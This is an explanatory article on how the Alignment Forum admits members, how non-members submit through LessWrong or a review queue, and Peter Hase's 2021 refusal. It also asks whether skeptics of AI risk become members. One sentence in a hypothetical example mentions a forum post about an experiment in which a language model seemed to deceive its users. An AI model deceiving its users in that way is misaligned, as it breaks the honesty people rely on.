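# Who receives Alignment Forum membership, and whether skeptics of AI risk are among them

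## What is the Alignment Forum, and who is invited to join it?

AI alignment is research on making artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals people intend for them. Many alignment researchers think a very capable system with the wrong goals could cause a catastrophe, but they disagree widely about how likely that is.

The Alignment Forum is a website where AI alignment researchers publish and discuss their work. It opened in 2018, and anyone can read it. Only members can post and comment without review, and they join by invitation. The team behind LessWrong, an older discussion site that covers more subjects, built the forum and runs it. The two sites share software, user accounts and a database. Everything posted on the Alignment Forum also appears on LessWrong, but a LessWrong post appears on the Alignment Forum only if an authorized user promotes it.

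No public list of members seems to exist, so the evidence on whether the forum admits skeptics of high AI risk has to come from what the organisers have written about admission and what individuals have said about their own status. Skeptics here are people who argue that catastrophe from misaligned AI is unlikely, or much less likely than prominent pessimists say.

### From a mailing list to the Alignment Forum

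The Alignment Forum grew out of a smaller, more mathematical site, the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum (or Agent Foundations Forum). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI safe, opened that site in March 2015. In its announcement, *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum* (2015), MIRI dedicated the site to technical discussion of the problems on its research agenda and similar ones.

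*Welcome, new contributors!* (LaVictoire, 2015) listed the problems that were on topic for the site, including decision theory (how an agent should choose when others can predict its choices), value learning (how a machine could work out what people value) and corrigibility (how to build a machine that does not resist correction). Existential risk, general progress in machine learning and human rationality were off topic unless a contributor applied them directly to a listed problem. The site therefore had little room for arguments about whether AI was dangerous.

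According to LaVictoire, many of its early users came from a closed email group on decision theory or had written relevant posts on LessWrong. At first only a few veterans of the email group could post. The organisers then let anyone with a Facebook login submit links to work published elsewhere, and a link became public once two members had liked it. Newcomers who submitted good original work could expect an invitation. The Alignment Forum's detailed rules are different, but it kept the principle that members vouch for outsiders' work and that good work can lead to membership.

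By 2018 the developers of both sites wanted to replace the old one. In *Announcing AlignmentForum.org beta*, posted on 10 July, Arnold (2018) explained that the old site was difficult to maintain and hard for new researchers to get started on. Alignment research had also spread well beyond MIRI's approach, and Arnold wanted people with different approaches to talk to each other. He described the new site as "semi-private". During the beta a few administrators invited the members, and the team had not yet decided how admission would work after the launch. Many of the first posts came from MIRI's summer fellows programme, whose participants had spent a day writing up ideas for the site. One LessWrong user immediately objected to "explicit status stratification", because only people moderators had approved would get the new votes and the symbol that came with them.

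The Alignment Forum officially launched on 29 October 2018. In *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, Oliver Habryka (2018), then the lead developer of LessWrong, set out two aims: better introductory material and easier ways for newcomers to join the discussion. His team imported the posts from the Agent Foundations Forum and planned to close the old site within weeks. An encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, reproduces the team's statement of purpose from that month. The team's first priority was to avert catastrophic outcomes from unaligned AI, and it thought an online hub for researchers was the best contribution it could make.

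LessWrong and the Alignment Forum now both belong to Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit that described the forum's original goal in a December 2025 appeal for donations. It said that in 2017 a newcomer could hardly learn the field from public material, or needed more than 200 hours to do so, because so much of the knowledge was passed on in conversations with a few researchers. By 2020, it said, about 20 to 30 hours of reading were enough for many people. Lightcone made these estimates while raising money, but they show that the founders wanted a wide readership and a small group of writers. An administrator has at times talked of renaming the forum, or of closing it and leaving its role to others, but Lightcone still listed it among its projects in the 2025 appeal.

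### What membership allows

Only members can post and comment on the Alignment Forum without review or promote other people's content to it, according to *Welcome & FAQ!*, which the LessWrong team published in August 2021. A promoted LessWrong post or comment appears on both sites. Its author keeps ownership of the text and can answer comments on it.

Promotion also changes what a non-member can do. A LessWrong user whose post or comment has reached the Alignment Forum can vote on content there and can start to earn Alignment Forum karma, a score that comes from votes on a person's work on that site. A user with no promoted work has neither. The powers of the four kinds of user compare as follows:

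| | Member | Non-member with promoted work | LessWrong user with no promoted work | Reader without an account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the Alignment Forum | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Comment on the LessWrong copy of a forum post | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Post and comment on the forum without review | Yes | Only in discussions of their own promoted work | No | No |
| Submit work to the forum for review (since August 2021) | No need | Yes | Yes | No |
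| Vote on forum content and earn Alignment Forum karma | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Promote other people's work | Yes | No | No | No |

An administrator once explained that any member could promote a comment to the forum, but only eight people could move another person's post there from LessWrong. Other members could suggest a post, and one of the eight would usually process the suggestion. By 2021, the team was saying that every member could promote both posts and comments.

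### Why a profile page does not prove membership

Because the sites share accounts, every LessWrong user can log in to the Alignment Forum. At the launch, non-members who logged in saw the words "not a member" in the corner of the screen. Once a moderator or member promotes something by a non-member, the forum has a profile page showing that person's name and promoted work, much like a member's. One non-member complained to the moderators that promotion had been haphazard, and that visitors to the profile could get a misleading picture of their alignment work from the few pieces promoted.

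A co-author of an Alignment Forum post may also not be a member. Hase (2021), in *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership*, pointed out that he was listed as co-author of a post on the forum although he was not a member. Habryka replied that most users with posts there did not have membership. The forum's team reported in *Welcome & FAQ!* that by August 2021 several hundred researchers had contributed about two thousand posts and nine thousand comments, while the forum had at most about a hundred members. This suggests that most contributors were not members.

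Having Alignment Forum karma doesn't prove that someone is a member, because anyone can begin to collect it once one of their posts or comments reaches the site. Habryka's launch announcement described this second score as specific to Alignment Forum members, but the team corrected this when a user asked. A high score shows only that people on the forum liked someone's work. A comment in a forum discussion doesn't prove membership either, since it may have started on LessWrong. At one time, the software automatically promoted a LessWrong comment whenever a member replied to it from the forum.

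The remaining evidence is statements by people in a position to know. Members may disclose their own membership, as one participant did in the discussion that followed Hase's complaint. A moderator or close collaborator may also disclose it, as Hase did when he wrote that his co-author, Owen Shen, already belonged to the forum. Counting the skeptics among the members requires a statement of this kind for each person.

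### Whom the moderators choose

The team has always described the membership by its institutions. At the launch it named six:

- the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre at Oxford
- the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), at the University of California, Berkeley
- DeepMind and OpenAI, two companies that develop AI
- MIRI
- Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk

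The members were researchers at these and similar organisations, together with their collaborators. The team repeated this description almost word for word in *Welcome & FAQ!*, adding the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC). It said the forum was also for people with no professional or social ties to these institutions, and advised them to begin on LessWrong.

In 2018, the team was in talks with researchers at CHAI, DeepMind, OpenAI and MIRI, and planned to appoint a moderator from each institution who could invite new members. The team reasoned that these moderators would know the field and their own colleagues far better than a website's designers could.

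It is unclear how much of this plan the team carried out. At one time, the eight people who could move posts included Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski of MIRI, and Rohin Shah, who was at CHAI when the forum opened and at DeepMind by August 2021. So researchers from some of the chosen organisations did receive moderating powers, but these were powers to promote posts, and no published account seems to show anyone inviting members on behalf of one of the four organisations. A moderator told Hase in 2021 that nobody was then responsible for making people members, so the four invited moderators, if they ever existed, were not running admissions by that time.

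Habryka announced a more automated route to membership at the launch. The software would recommend candidates to the moderators, who would make the decision. It would select people whose content members often promoted and who had earned significant karma from members.

The most concrete account of a membership decision comes from a moderator replying to a new member who had asked why they were approved. The moderator explained that for some time nobody had paid much attention to promoting posts or adding users. Then, shortly before a writing day at MIRI's summer programme, the moderator went through a pile of old applications and approved three or four people. The moderator described three pathways to membership: writing good comments on LessWrong that were then promoted, having done alignment work that the moderator already knew by name and thought good, or coming to an event whose participants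 the moderators thought should be members. In future, the moderator expected to read a candidate's comments on forum posts and consider whether they were the kind to promote reliably, but found it harder to put into words what made a comment helpful or insightful.

Someone the moderators don't know can join only through LessWrong. Being recognised by name and attending the right event both favour people already in the same circles, although an outsider might qualify by having written well-known papers.

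An application form existed from the start, but Habryka told Hase, whose own applications had gone unanswered, that the team did not reply to applications individually and was very unlikely to accept almost any of them. The team kept them as information for occasional rounds of invitations that it started itself. It basically never invited anyone without both its trust and a long record of alignment work it thought good. Hase replied that this criterion was clearer and stricter than anything on the form, and that without examples of sufficient records or an acceptance rate, outsiders could not tell how strong a record they needed.

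Paid work in the field is not enough to qualify for membership. The team wrote in *Welcome & FAQ!* that even a professional alignment researcher doing really great work would probably be offered membership only after "multiple existing Alignment Forum members are excited to see your work". Until then, the researcher's posts would go through the review queue, which the team introduced that month for direct submissions by non-members.

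A board is above the moderators and oversees major decisions about the forum. It consists of representatives of major alignment organisations and some independent members. *Welcome & FAQ!* does not name them or indicate whether they look at individual invitations, so the board's influence on who becomes a member is unknown.

### Why the bar is high

The team limits membership mainly because members act as curators. Anyone who can promote content decides what all the other readers see, and the team wants to give that power only to people whose judgement it trusts. Habryka made the same point to Hase. He thought membership was less like being an author and more like sitting on a conference committee or editing a journal, and in his experience the way into those positions was opaque and difficult too.

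One member in the discussion of Hase's post was surprised by Habryka's argument, having occasionally promoted a comment but never anyone else's post. The reply was that a few users did almost all of the promoting and most did very little. Habryka's argument can still hold, since a careless member could flood the site, but the team sets the bar for every member based on a job that only a handful of them do.

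Another reason was that almost all the researchers the team consulted when it set up the site did not want to take part in an open online forum, because most such forums are of low quality. Habryka wrote that nearly all of the forum's value to them came from its being closed. Members could expect whatever appeared there to be worth reading, and could link to it without worrying about the comments underneath.

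One of the people who helped design the system wrote in the same discussion that the standard for membership was opaque "by necessity", because it is difficult to know who is suitable. To make up for this, the designers had tried to make membership matter as little as possible. People without it would post on LessWrong, and the good posts would then reach the Alignment Forum. By 2021 this designer thought the arrangement was obviously not working very well and favoured giving individuals more direct access, but did not know how to do so without a lot of extra work.

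### How many members there are

In October 2018 the team put the number of members at about 50–100. It gave the same range for the number of people working in the field, so the forum was to include more or less everyone who did alignment research. *Welcome & FAQ!*, from August 2021, again gives the figure as "about 50-100".

The matching figures are only weak evidence that the membership stayed the same size. The later text repeats much of the earlier one, moderators had approved at least a few people in between, and the range is so wide that the membership could have doubled and still been within it. Both texts also warn that the group would grow slowly. The forum's about page still had the 2021 wording in November 2026, and there seems to be no later public figure. Users had already told the team that the page's reading list was out of date, and someone from the team agreed that it needed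 work, so the membership figure may be just as old. Even slow growth over five years could have taken the membership past a hundred.

The field has meanwhile grown a great deal, as one administrator has acknowledged. If membership stayed near its old size, the forum went from including most alignment researchers to a small fraction of them. The rule that professional work is not enough for membership would have excluded few people in 2018 but excludes many more now.

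### How members could reproduce their own views

The published criteria do not mention a person's opinion about the size of the risk from AI. But a group that chooses its own newcomers can reproduce its opinions without such a rule, and existing members' judgement enters at nearly every step of joining the Alignment Forum. A member or moderator has to notice a LessWrong author and promote the work, and people who can already vote on the forum supply the karma. Moderators then consider whether they would promote more work like it, and wait until several members are keen on it. If members tend to find work more exciting when it starts from premises they share, authors with other premises would receive fewer promotions, less karma and eventually fewer invitations, even if nobody rejected them for their conclusions.

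Skeptics could be scarce even if members judged every submission fairly. Someone who thinks misaligned AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe has less reason to spend years trying to prevent one, and so is less likely to have the long record of alignment research that the moderators look for.

The starting group also leaned towards concern about AI risk. The predecessor's users came from a decision theory email list and from LessWrong, and MIRI's summer fellows wrote many of the first posts of the beta. The team said its main reason for creating the forum was that misaligned AI may be the greatest risk civilisation has ever faced. An administrator recalled that basically everyone in alignment at the time had read "the sequences", a long series of essays on reasoning by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI and one of the best-known pessimists about AI. The same administrator still preferred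 to read interpretability research (the study of what goes on inside AI models) by people who knew those essays, because they give a grounding in probability and the philosophy of science. Readers could also get that grounding elsewhere, and preferring people who share this education can easily lead to favouring the conclusions that usually come with it.

Some of the evidence points the other way. Arnold wanted the new forum because its predecessor had served a single school of thought. DeepMind and OpenAI build AI systems as well as studying their safety, and their researchers need not share MIRI's outlook. The team asked people invited to the beta how often they wanted to see various kinds of post, on a scale from 1 (once a year) to 5 (a third of everything they saw), and 34 answered. New theoretical research scored 4.4, new machine learning research 4.2, and informal discussion of research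 methods and background assumptions 4.1. Discussion of very basic questions about advanced AI scored 3.3, and general forecasting of when human-level AI might arrive scored 2.2. These early users wanted discussion of their field's assumptions almost as often as new results, so a skeptic who could offer it as alignment research would have had readers among them.

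## What happens when a non-member submits a post or comment?

Non-members can publish their writing on LessWrong, where a member or moderator may promote it to the Alignment Forum. They can also submit it on the Alignment Forum itself, where an administrator has to accept or reject it.

Suppose Nadia, a university researcher in machine learning, reads an Alignment Forum post about an experiment in which a language model seemed to deceive its users. She thinks the model was only copying a pattern in its training data, and she writes three paragraphs explaining why. She has used LessWrong for some years but is not a member of the Alignment Forum.

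### If she comments on LessWrong

Nadia can put her comment under the LessWrong copy of the post, where other users can vote on it and reply straight away. If a member promotes it, it will also appear under the Alignment Forum copy.

Nobody has to make that decision, and Nadia cannot tell whether anyone has considered it. Under Hase's complaint, *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, Habryka wrote that a relevant, high-quality comment usually reached the forum within a day. If it didn't, he advised authors to message the administrators through the site's chat button, and offered a straightforward answer within another 24 hours. He was getting one or two such requests a month and thought he could easily handle ten times as many. People who didn't ask were not necessarily content. Hase, for one, had never realised that the button opened a chat.

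An administrator said in 2019 that most of the non-members' comments that reached the forum seemed to be promoted because a member wanted to reply to them. Nadia therefore has the best chance of having a comment promoted if a member wants to argue with her. That could help a skeptic as much as anyone, provided members think the objection is worth answering.

### If she submits the comment on the Alignment Forum

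If Nadia logs in to the AI Alignment Forum instead, she sees a notice for non-members. According to the notice, her comment will enter a review queue and she will have a decision within three days, with an explanation of at least one sentence if the comment is rejected. Meanwhile, the comment goes up on LessWrong, where anyone can discuss it and she can edit it, and it stays there whatever the decision.

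Bloom's *AF Non Member Submission Success* explains that a non-member who submits a comment gets a confirmation message and can find the comment in a list of pending submissions on her profile. Direct submission therefore gives her everything a LessWrong comment would, plus a deadline and a reason.

The administrators take the response on LessWrong into account. *Welcome & FAQ!* says, for example, that a text several Alignment Forum members are already discussing there is probably a good fit for the forum. The team has not explained how much this response counts, or whether a cool response can lead them to reject a submission. If it counts for a lot, an author whose views are unpopular on LessWrong is at a disadvantage on the Alignment Forum too, even though an administrator is sure to read the work.

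### When authors can answer comments

If Nadia's comment reaches the forum by either route, she can answer replies to it there without another review. To comment on a different post, she has to post on LessWrong or join the queue again.

Until 2021 the software gave this right to the main author of a post but not to co-authors. When Hase ran into this, Habryka called it a bug and said he would fix it that night. Co-authors also couldn't edit their posts, but Habryka left that unchanged because it was unclear who should be able to change what, and a proper permissions system would have taken a lot of work.

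### New users face another check

LessWrong's moderators read each new user's first post or comment before it goes live, according to LessWrong's *[New] Rejected Content Section*, a 2023 announcement. The team does not mention this check in the forum's notice to non-members. If Nadia had opened her account that morning, her comment would presumably have to pass the check even if she submitted it through the Alignment Forum.

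The moderators are especially strict about writing on AI. Their standard reasons for rejecting a first submission include covering AI at a beginner's level, ignoring earlier discussion that LessWrong readers already know, and not responding to basic arguments about the topic. LessWrong also warns first-time commenters that moderators may reject submissions that make reasoning mistakes covered in "the sequences", Yudkowsky's essays. When the team was introducing these checks, it rejected about nine comments a day, while two or three a day from fairly new users met the standard. Users whose first submission is accepted can at first make up to three comments a day and one post a week.

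These criteria concern how people argue, and the moderators apply them to enthusiasts and skeptics alike. But an outsider who doubts that AI is dangerous may well not know which objections LessWrong users have already debated many times, and can be rejected at this stage without any Alignment Forum member seeing the argument. The team tries to make rejection less painful by telling newcomers to start with something short and inviting them to contest a rejection by message or in public.

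### What a non-member met before August 2021

Before the queue existed, Nadia could not have submitted anything on the forum. If she had logged in, she would have read "You must be approved by an admin to comment on the AI Alignment Forum". The message contained nothing about commenting on LessWrong instead. A user in the discussion of Hase's complaint thought this would confuse anyone familiar with journals and conferences but not with the site.

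Because of a bug, visitors who had not logged in saw a comment box. The site asked them to log in only after they submitted a comment. If their account did not belong to a member, the box then disappeared, and there was no obvious way to get the text back.

The bug was discovered when Steven Byrnes, who wrote posts for the forum, asked what the button did. He had not tried it himself because someone might have had to delete his test comment. He had been planning to end some of his posts with an email address and a link to the LessWrong copy, but thought he would have to disguise the link because the forum's software turned LessWrong links into forum links. A moderator called the loss of text "a terrible experience" and promised to fix the bug. It had gone unnoticed for a long time, so nobody knows how many people left after losing a comment.

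Non-members therefore depended on someone noticing their work on LessWrong. The user who complained in October 2019 about haphazard promotion had written several posts about alignment, but only one, a comparison of decision theories, had reached the forum. The user thought three others deserved promotion more, including a post about deliberation and a question about coordination between AI projects. When a post stayed on LessWrong, its author could not tell whether every moderator had read it and decided against it or they had been busy and missed it. The user asked the moderators to explain how they chose posts, give authors more control, or remove all the user's work from the forum.

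An administrator replied that the moderators had more likely missed the posts. Someone who could move posts to the forum agreed, and admitted to promoting them "pretty haphazardly" and said they might never have promoted one they didn't already know. This is one author's case, but the moderators' replies support the complaint. At that time, a post's absence from the forum was no evidence that anyone had judged it, and authors the moderators didn't already follow were more likely to be overlooked.

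### The argument over a queue

Hase wanted non-members to be able to ask for promotion and to learn why they had not received it. He felt that posting on LessWrong was "a waiting-and-hoping game". Habryka resisted a queue for several reasons.

One problem was the amount of work. Habryka estimated that giving feedback on every submission would keep two or three people busy full-time. Without that staff, the moderators would have to reject most submissions with no explanation, and he expected authors to become angry and feel even more powerless. He thought many similar forums had either lowered their standards or closed because their moderators burned out.

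He also worried about wasting authors' time. Someone might spend dozens of hours on a post and only then learn that it had been rejected. People he had talked to often gave this as a main reason for not publishing in journals. In an ordinary queue, a comment also gets no votes or replies until somebody reviews it, which can take days. On LessWrong, authors got a response immediately and could regard promotion to the forum as a bonus. A moderator added in the same discussion that most direct submissions would not suit the forum, so a queue would mainly produce rejections.

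Hase answered that the existing system already rejected people without giving a reason. Authors did not know when members looked at their posts or how they decided, so silence left them at least as powerless as an unexplained rejection would. He thought more explanation should reduce resentment, as long as the moderators were clear about how much to expect. People told to expect one sentence might complain about the rule, but they would have no reason to feel cheated when they got one sentence. Anyone angered by a one-sentence explanation would probably be angrier to get none.

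They also disagreed about trial memberships, which Hase had suggested as a way to let people in while keeping the standard high. Habryka replied that people hate to lose something they have had. Almost everyone he consulted when setting up the forum expected candidates to be disappointed or angry if a trial ended without membership, even if the team had warned them not to count on it. He had felt the same frustration after internships that were never likely to lead to a job. Hase accepted that people react this way, but pointed out that non-members were shut out anyway. He suspected that a community that would not try people out was not healthy enough to grow, or did not want to.

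Neither Hase nor Habryka had figures on how rejected authors behave. Hase had the stronger case on explanations, because Habryka was comparing a queue with a system that gave just as little explanation. Habryka's point about wasted work was harder to answer, and it shaped the design he later proposed.

### What the team adopted

Later in the same discussion, Habryka proposed publishing each submission on LessWrong immediately while reviewing it for the Alignment Forum. Authors would get votes and replies while they waited, and a rejected post would still have readers. An administrator would decide within three business days and give a reason for any rejection, which could be a single sentence. Habryka thought the team probably had the capacity for this, and described it as a trial that he would reverse if he turned out to be wrong.

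The system that opened in August 2021 is almost the same. The deadline became three days, with no mention of business days, and explanations had to be at least one sentence long. Non-members also now get a notice explaining the system when they are about to submit, which addresses another complaint. Some people in the discussion thought confused users should have read the FAQ, which the team had pinned to the front page. Others replied that most users never read a manual, and one forum member had not noticed that the FAQ existed.

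The design does little for authors who do not want to appear on LessWrong. The queue gives them a deadline and a reason, but they still have to publish there. Habryka recognised that some people saw hardly any reward in posting on LessWrong, and that the old arrangement was worst for them because they did all the work of writing a post with less certainty about the outcome than a journal would give them. He considered letting authors choose to appear either on the Alignment Forum or nowhere, but expected that to become messy and complicated.

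One participant suggested letting forum members work through the queue together, much as experienced users do on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, which would have been faster and easier to expand. Habryka wanted his own team to run the queue for some months first to learn what went wrong, and perhaps ask for volunteers later. There seems to be no public record of whether he ever asked for them, and the published rules still give members no part in the formal review.

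### A few people do most of the promoting

Promotion from LessWrong continued alongside the queue. Habryka's impression in 2021 was that a handful of members still did nearly all of it. He gave no counts, but his impression fits what others reported. The member who had never promoted anyone else's post was not confident enough to decide alone and would suggest a suitable post to the moderators instead. Another had used the forum for some time without knowing that comments were regularly promoted from LessWrong.

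For a non-member like Nadia, the range of opinion among all members may therefore matter less than the interests of the few who promote content. Skeptical arguments will reach the forum if those few find them stimulating, even if most members dislike them. Having many open-minded but inactive members will not help if the few who promote content find the arguments tiresome. The queue reduces this dependence, since an administrator has to consider every submission, but it means an even smaller group decides.

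### Complaints from individual users

Several users have complained that they cannot get in. One was frustrated that AI posts of middling quality were getting lost on LessWrong. This user wanted the Alignment Forum to have a section for long, rough drafts and objected to "not even" being allowed to post on the forum. The complaint seems to date from after August 2021. If so, the user either had not heard of the queue or did not think it counted as being allowed to post. Another commenter thought the threshold for submitting to the forum was so high that LessWrong had become the real alignment forum.

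One user complained on the EA Forum after LessWrong banned them. They had submitted a first post to LessWrong proposing a measure of AI alignment. They said they were told it was too simple and then, after they added detail, too complex. A moderator said they had a policy of not reading the post closely enough to make the decision, and did not expect to approve any version of it as a first post. The user tried the chat button, private messages and email, then raised the matter in an open discussion thread and was banned. The user blamed gatekeeping and an echo chamber.

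This account gives only one side and omits the moderators' reasons for the ban. An EA Forum reader found the rejected post's ideas scattered and very hard to follow, and the user agreed that it could be better organized. LessWrong rejected the post at its check on new users, so the case is not evidence about the Alignment Forum's own queue. It does show that someone can follow most of the team's advice, by starting on LessWrong and asking the moderators for help, and still never reach the people who decide what appears on the Alignment Forum.

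### Is the queue still working in 2026?

The rules have not changed. The AI Alignment Forum's confirmation message still included the three-day deadline in February 2026, and the notice to non-members contained the same promises in August. In November the forum still offered direct submission in its FAQ, and new posts were appearing on its front page. So the forum is active and officially accepts submissions, but people may no longer be acting on these notices.

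The administrators may not be able to keep to three days. The team that runs the forum also moderates LessWrong, where new content had more than tripled, Lightcone Infrastructure reported in December 2025. Much of it broke the site's rules on AI-generated text, and enforcing them took drastically more work. New tools had cut moderation time by about 40 percent, which would not make up for a tripling if each submission took as long to check as before. The forum's queue may still receive too few submissions for this to cause delays.

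The Alignment Forum team does not seem to have published how many submissions it receives, what share it accepts, how long authors wait or how often they get the promised explanation. LessWrong's *Moderation Log* shows rejected posts with the reason for each, such as heavy reliance on a language model, but the Alignment Forum appears to have no equivalent. Any explanation goes to the author privately, so outsiders cannot check whether skeptical submissions are rejected more often than others.

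## Why was an interpretability researcher refused membership in 2021?

The best-documented refusal of Alignment Forum membership is that of Peter Hase, then a PhD student at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill who worked on interpretability. The moderators thought his record of alignment research was not yet strong enough, but Habryka admitted that they knew little about interpretability and might be judging it badly.

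On 4 June 2021, Hase described his experience in a LessWrong post, *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, which drew 43 comments. LessWrong's *All of Peter Hase's Comments + Replies* confirms that Habryka answered him for the team.

### Three applications and no reply

Hase applied through the forum's website twice in 2020 and heard nothing. In the second application, he added that he did interpretability research and was partway through a PhD. He had started writing a long review of the field in August, and Owen Shen of the University of California, San Diego, later joined him. Shen was already a member and knew one of the moderators, so he asked on Hase's behalf in December.

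The moderator suggested posting the review on LessWrong so that the team could promote it from there. Hase and Shen declined because Shen could post it on the Alignment Forum from his own account. Sometime between December and April, Hase applied a third time. He explained that he was working with a member and tried to make clear that he would not fill the forum with poor work, but again nobody answered.

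In April 2021, a week before the review was due to be posted, Shen contacted a moderator again. This time Hase learned that people mainly became members by posting on LessWrong until the moderators admitted them. The moderator offered to list him as a co-author and to promote his comments from the LessWrong copy. Hase acknowledged that this would have solved his immediate problem of answering readers. Shen posted the review, corrected its typos and handled the comments on the forum.

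In *Opinions on Interpretable Machine Learning and 70 Summaries of Recent Papers*, Hase and Shen summarised 70 papers, listed another 90 and gave their opinion of each area of research. They thought the field had made clear progress, for example in identifying concepts that certain neurons represent and in finding the training data that influenced a particular prediction. But they criticised the way many papers scored a model's explanation by how closely it matched one written by a person, which can reward explanations that are convincing but false. Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, commented that the post was "great" and amounted to about three months of newsletters on interpretability alone.

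A week or two later, Shen asked whether the review had changed anything. A moderator replied that they would not make Hase a member, and that his posts would do just as well on LessWrong and mostly reach the forum anyway. Nobody, it turned out, was responsible for admitting members. The moderator did not want to decide alone and promised to ask the team. Soon after, the moderator wrote again that they would be too busy for a few weeks and that Hase and Shen should try someone else. About two weeks later, Hase published his complaint.

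### The reasons the team gave

Habryka apologised and explained that the team used applications only to inform its own rounds of invitations. Hase had expected a reply when he pressed "submit".

The form text Habryka quoted partly supports each of them. It warned that the forum accepted very few new members and recommended LessWrong, which it described as one of the main sources of new members. If the wording was the same in 2020, Hase could have known the usual route months before April. But the quoted text did not warn applicants that they would get no answer. Someone who hears nothing for months can't tell whether the team has rejected their application or hasn't looked at it yet.

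Habryka attributed part of the delay to how Shen had made contact. Shen had written on Facebook Messenger to Ben Pace, a member of the LessWrong team who was not very involved in the forum. After looking at the chat logs, Habryka thought Pace had mistaken the messages for a casual chat between friends and had been busy with other projects both times. He considered this mostly the team's failure. A message through the site's chat button would probably have been answered faster. Hase got replies only because a friend of his knew a moderator, and he thought this raised questions about fairness. He later warned that a membership based so heavily on trust could look like "an old boys' club".

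Hase then asked whether his record was good enough, and said he would not mind the answer either way. Habryka replied that the team had decided it wasn't, at least for the moment. He liked the review, but would want more highly relevant papers or really great references. He said the team would probably ask other people in the field whether they had got value out of Hase's work before it made a final decision.

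Shah's comment on the review suggests that at least one of them had. That does not show the decision was wrong, because a survey of other people's papers is weaker evidence of research ability than original work. But Hase had also done original work. Hase and Shen mentioned that a few of the 70 papers were their own, and Habryka did not say whether the moderators had read any of them.

Habryka was not confident in the decision. He wrote that the moderators "might have a particular blindspot around transparency work". He had not looked much into the literature. Interpretability researchers could publish in ordinary computer science journals and talk to an established field, so he did not see a lot of their work, and he thought the other moderators didn't either. He had recently come to think that interpretability mattered more for alignment than he had believed. He thought it quite plausible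 that he would change the policy and "feel really silly" about having thought Hase fell short.

His explanation fits what others have reported about where alignment researchers can publish. *An Alignment Journal* says that a planned journal will begin with conceptual and theoretical research, because people commonly report that existing conferences serve it poorly. Researchers who do such work have had more reason to post on the Alignment Forum, so its moderators are more likely to recognise their names than those of researchers with good conferences of their own. Being recognised was one route to membership, so the moderators can overlook someone because that person is doing well elsewhere.

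Interpretability specialists had a similar problem. Hase and Shen found that researchers who published at machine learning, language and computer vision conferences formed separate clusters, and often did not cite extremely similar work from the others. Moderators with a different background could hardly have followed all of this research. Journal editors who receive a paper outside their expertise can send it to a specialist. Habryka's plan to ask for references would have given the moderators similar help, but nobody seems to have carried it out for Hase, and it can only help candidates the moderators are already considering.

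### Hase's four concerns

Hase argued more broadly that a closed forum was bad for the field because it missed contributions from people with useful things to say. He accepted that membership should have a standard, but expected that the moderators were overlooking people who met it. Habryka answered that good comments by outsiders still reached the forum through LessWrong. Hase granted that this might bring in most of them, though neither knew how many were missed.

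The person who had helped design the system, and who defended high standards in the same discussion, disagreed with Hase most on this point. They expected an open forum to attract many more low-quality posts and especially comments. LessWrong's comments were pretty good, which was evidence against this prediction, but quality might hold for a while and then slowly decline. A forum is also much easier to open than to close again, because closing it would require moderators to make hard decisions about people who were already taking part.

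Hase also worried about the field's reputation. He wrote that most of the AI community still regarded long-term AI safety as a fringe concern, and that candidates for professorships kept it out of their job talks because they would not get an offer if they mentioned it, except maybe at Berkeley. He thought AI researchers would take the field even less seriously if they found out that its forum was closed to them. Habryka was not very worried, because closed venues are normal in academia and alignment researchers held more of their discussion in public than almost any academic field he could think of. Hase agreed that the forum had made the research more visible, but thought this did nothing to make the community easier to join.

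He also found it odd that people had to go through a rationality site to join an AI safety forum. He had a general academic audience on Twitter and had not wanted the review to appear only on LessWrong, because he thought most newcomers would see the site as a place to discuss rationality. Habryka replied that people rarely check several forums regularly, and that earlier online alignment forums had usually failed because too few people kept checking them. He said many of the researchers he most wanted were already reading LessWrong, so combining the sites gave the new forum enough participants to survive.

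Hase found that plausible but asked whether it was still necessary. He suggested giving the Alignment Forum a second channel for new posters, so that members could choose good posts without visiting LessWrong, or admitting more members to share the work. Habryka feared that a completely separate forum would lose its participants. He also thought LessWrong's culture was good for alignment research, and his team was already swamped. He would have been much more willing to change the relationship between the sites if he had had a small dedicated team.

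Hase's last concern was that people would come to associate AI safety with one side of a culture war, as had happened with climate change. LessWrong gave a prominent place to essays by Scott Alexander, a blogger who had become controversial after coverage in the *New York Times*. Hase wondered whether he was worrying too much, but Habryka called the concern valid. The founders had discussed it with people at length and decided that the benefits of the connection with LessWrong were worth the risk.

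### What "closed" meant

Much of the disagreement came from two independent meanings of "closed". Hase meant that an ordinary person could not become a member, since nobody was processing applications. He understood Habryka to mean that little content met the standard for being shown.

It helps to compare what people could do on the Alignment Forum in June 2021 with what they can do at an academic journal or conference:

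| | Alignment Forum, June 2021 | Academic journal or conference |
|---|---|---|
| Who can read? | Anyone | Often anyone in computer science; otherwise it varies |
| Who can submit work? | Anyone, by posting on LessWrong and hoping for promotion or asking for it | Anyone |
| Who can publish without approval? | Members | Normally nobody |
| Who selects other people's work? | Members and moderators | Editors, reviewers and committees |

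They agreed about reading but disagreed about submission. Habryka thought that writing a LessWrong post, and perhaps messaging an administrator, was equivalent to submitting to a journal and much less trouble. Hase replied that he had found it easier to get one of his safety papers into an AI conference, and to discuss it with researchers there, than to get the review onto the forum.

Both could be right about their own experience. Habryka noted that people in computer science are used to conferences and have already cleared many of the barriers, while the bar looks much higher to a non-academic like him. An academic would have no reason to guess that LessWrong posts can move to the Alignment Forum, which a LessWrong regular would know.

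Hase wanted to post and comment directly where the discussion was taking place, not just to submit work. Journals don't let authors publish without approval either, so they are closed in the same sense. Conferences are a better comparison for him, because someone who presents a paper at one can also talk to the other speakers about theirs. On the Alignment Forum, a non-member could not join the discussion of anyone else's post without another promotion.

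Hase eventually stopped arguing about the definition. He wrote that some people would be satisfied with access through LessWrong and others would want direct access. He did not know how many people were in each group or whose preferences should matter most.

The designer decided that their first reply had mixed up different meanings of "open", and came to agree with Hase that individuals should have more direct access.

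### Is a member more like an author or an editor?

Habryka compared members to editors, which is accurate in one respect, since both can decide which other people's work should appear. Hase called the comparison "a huge shift" in how he thought of membership.

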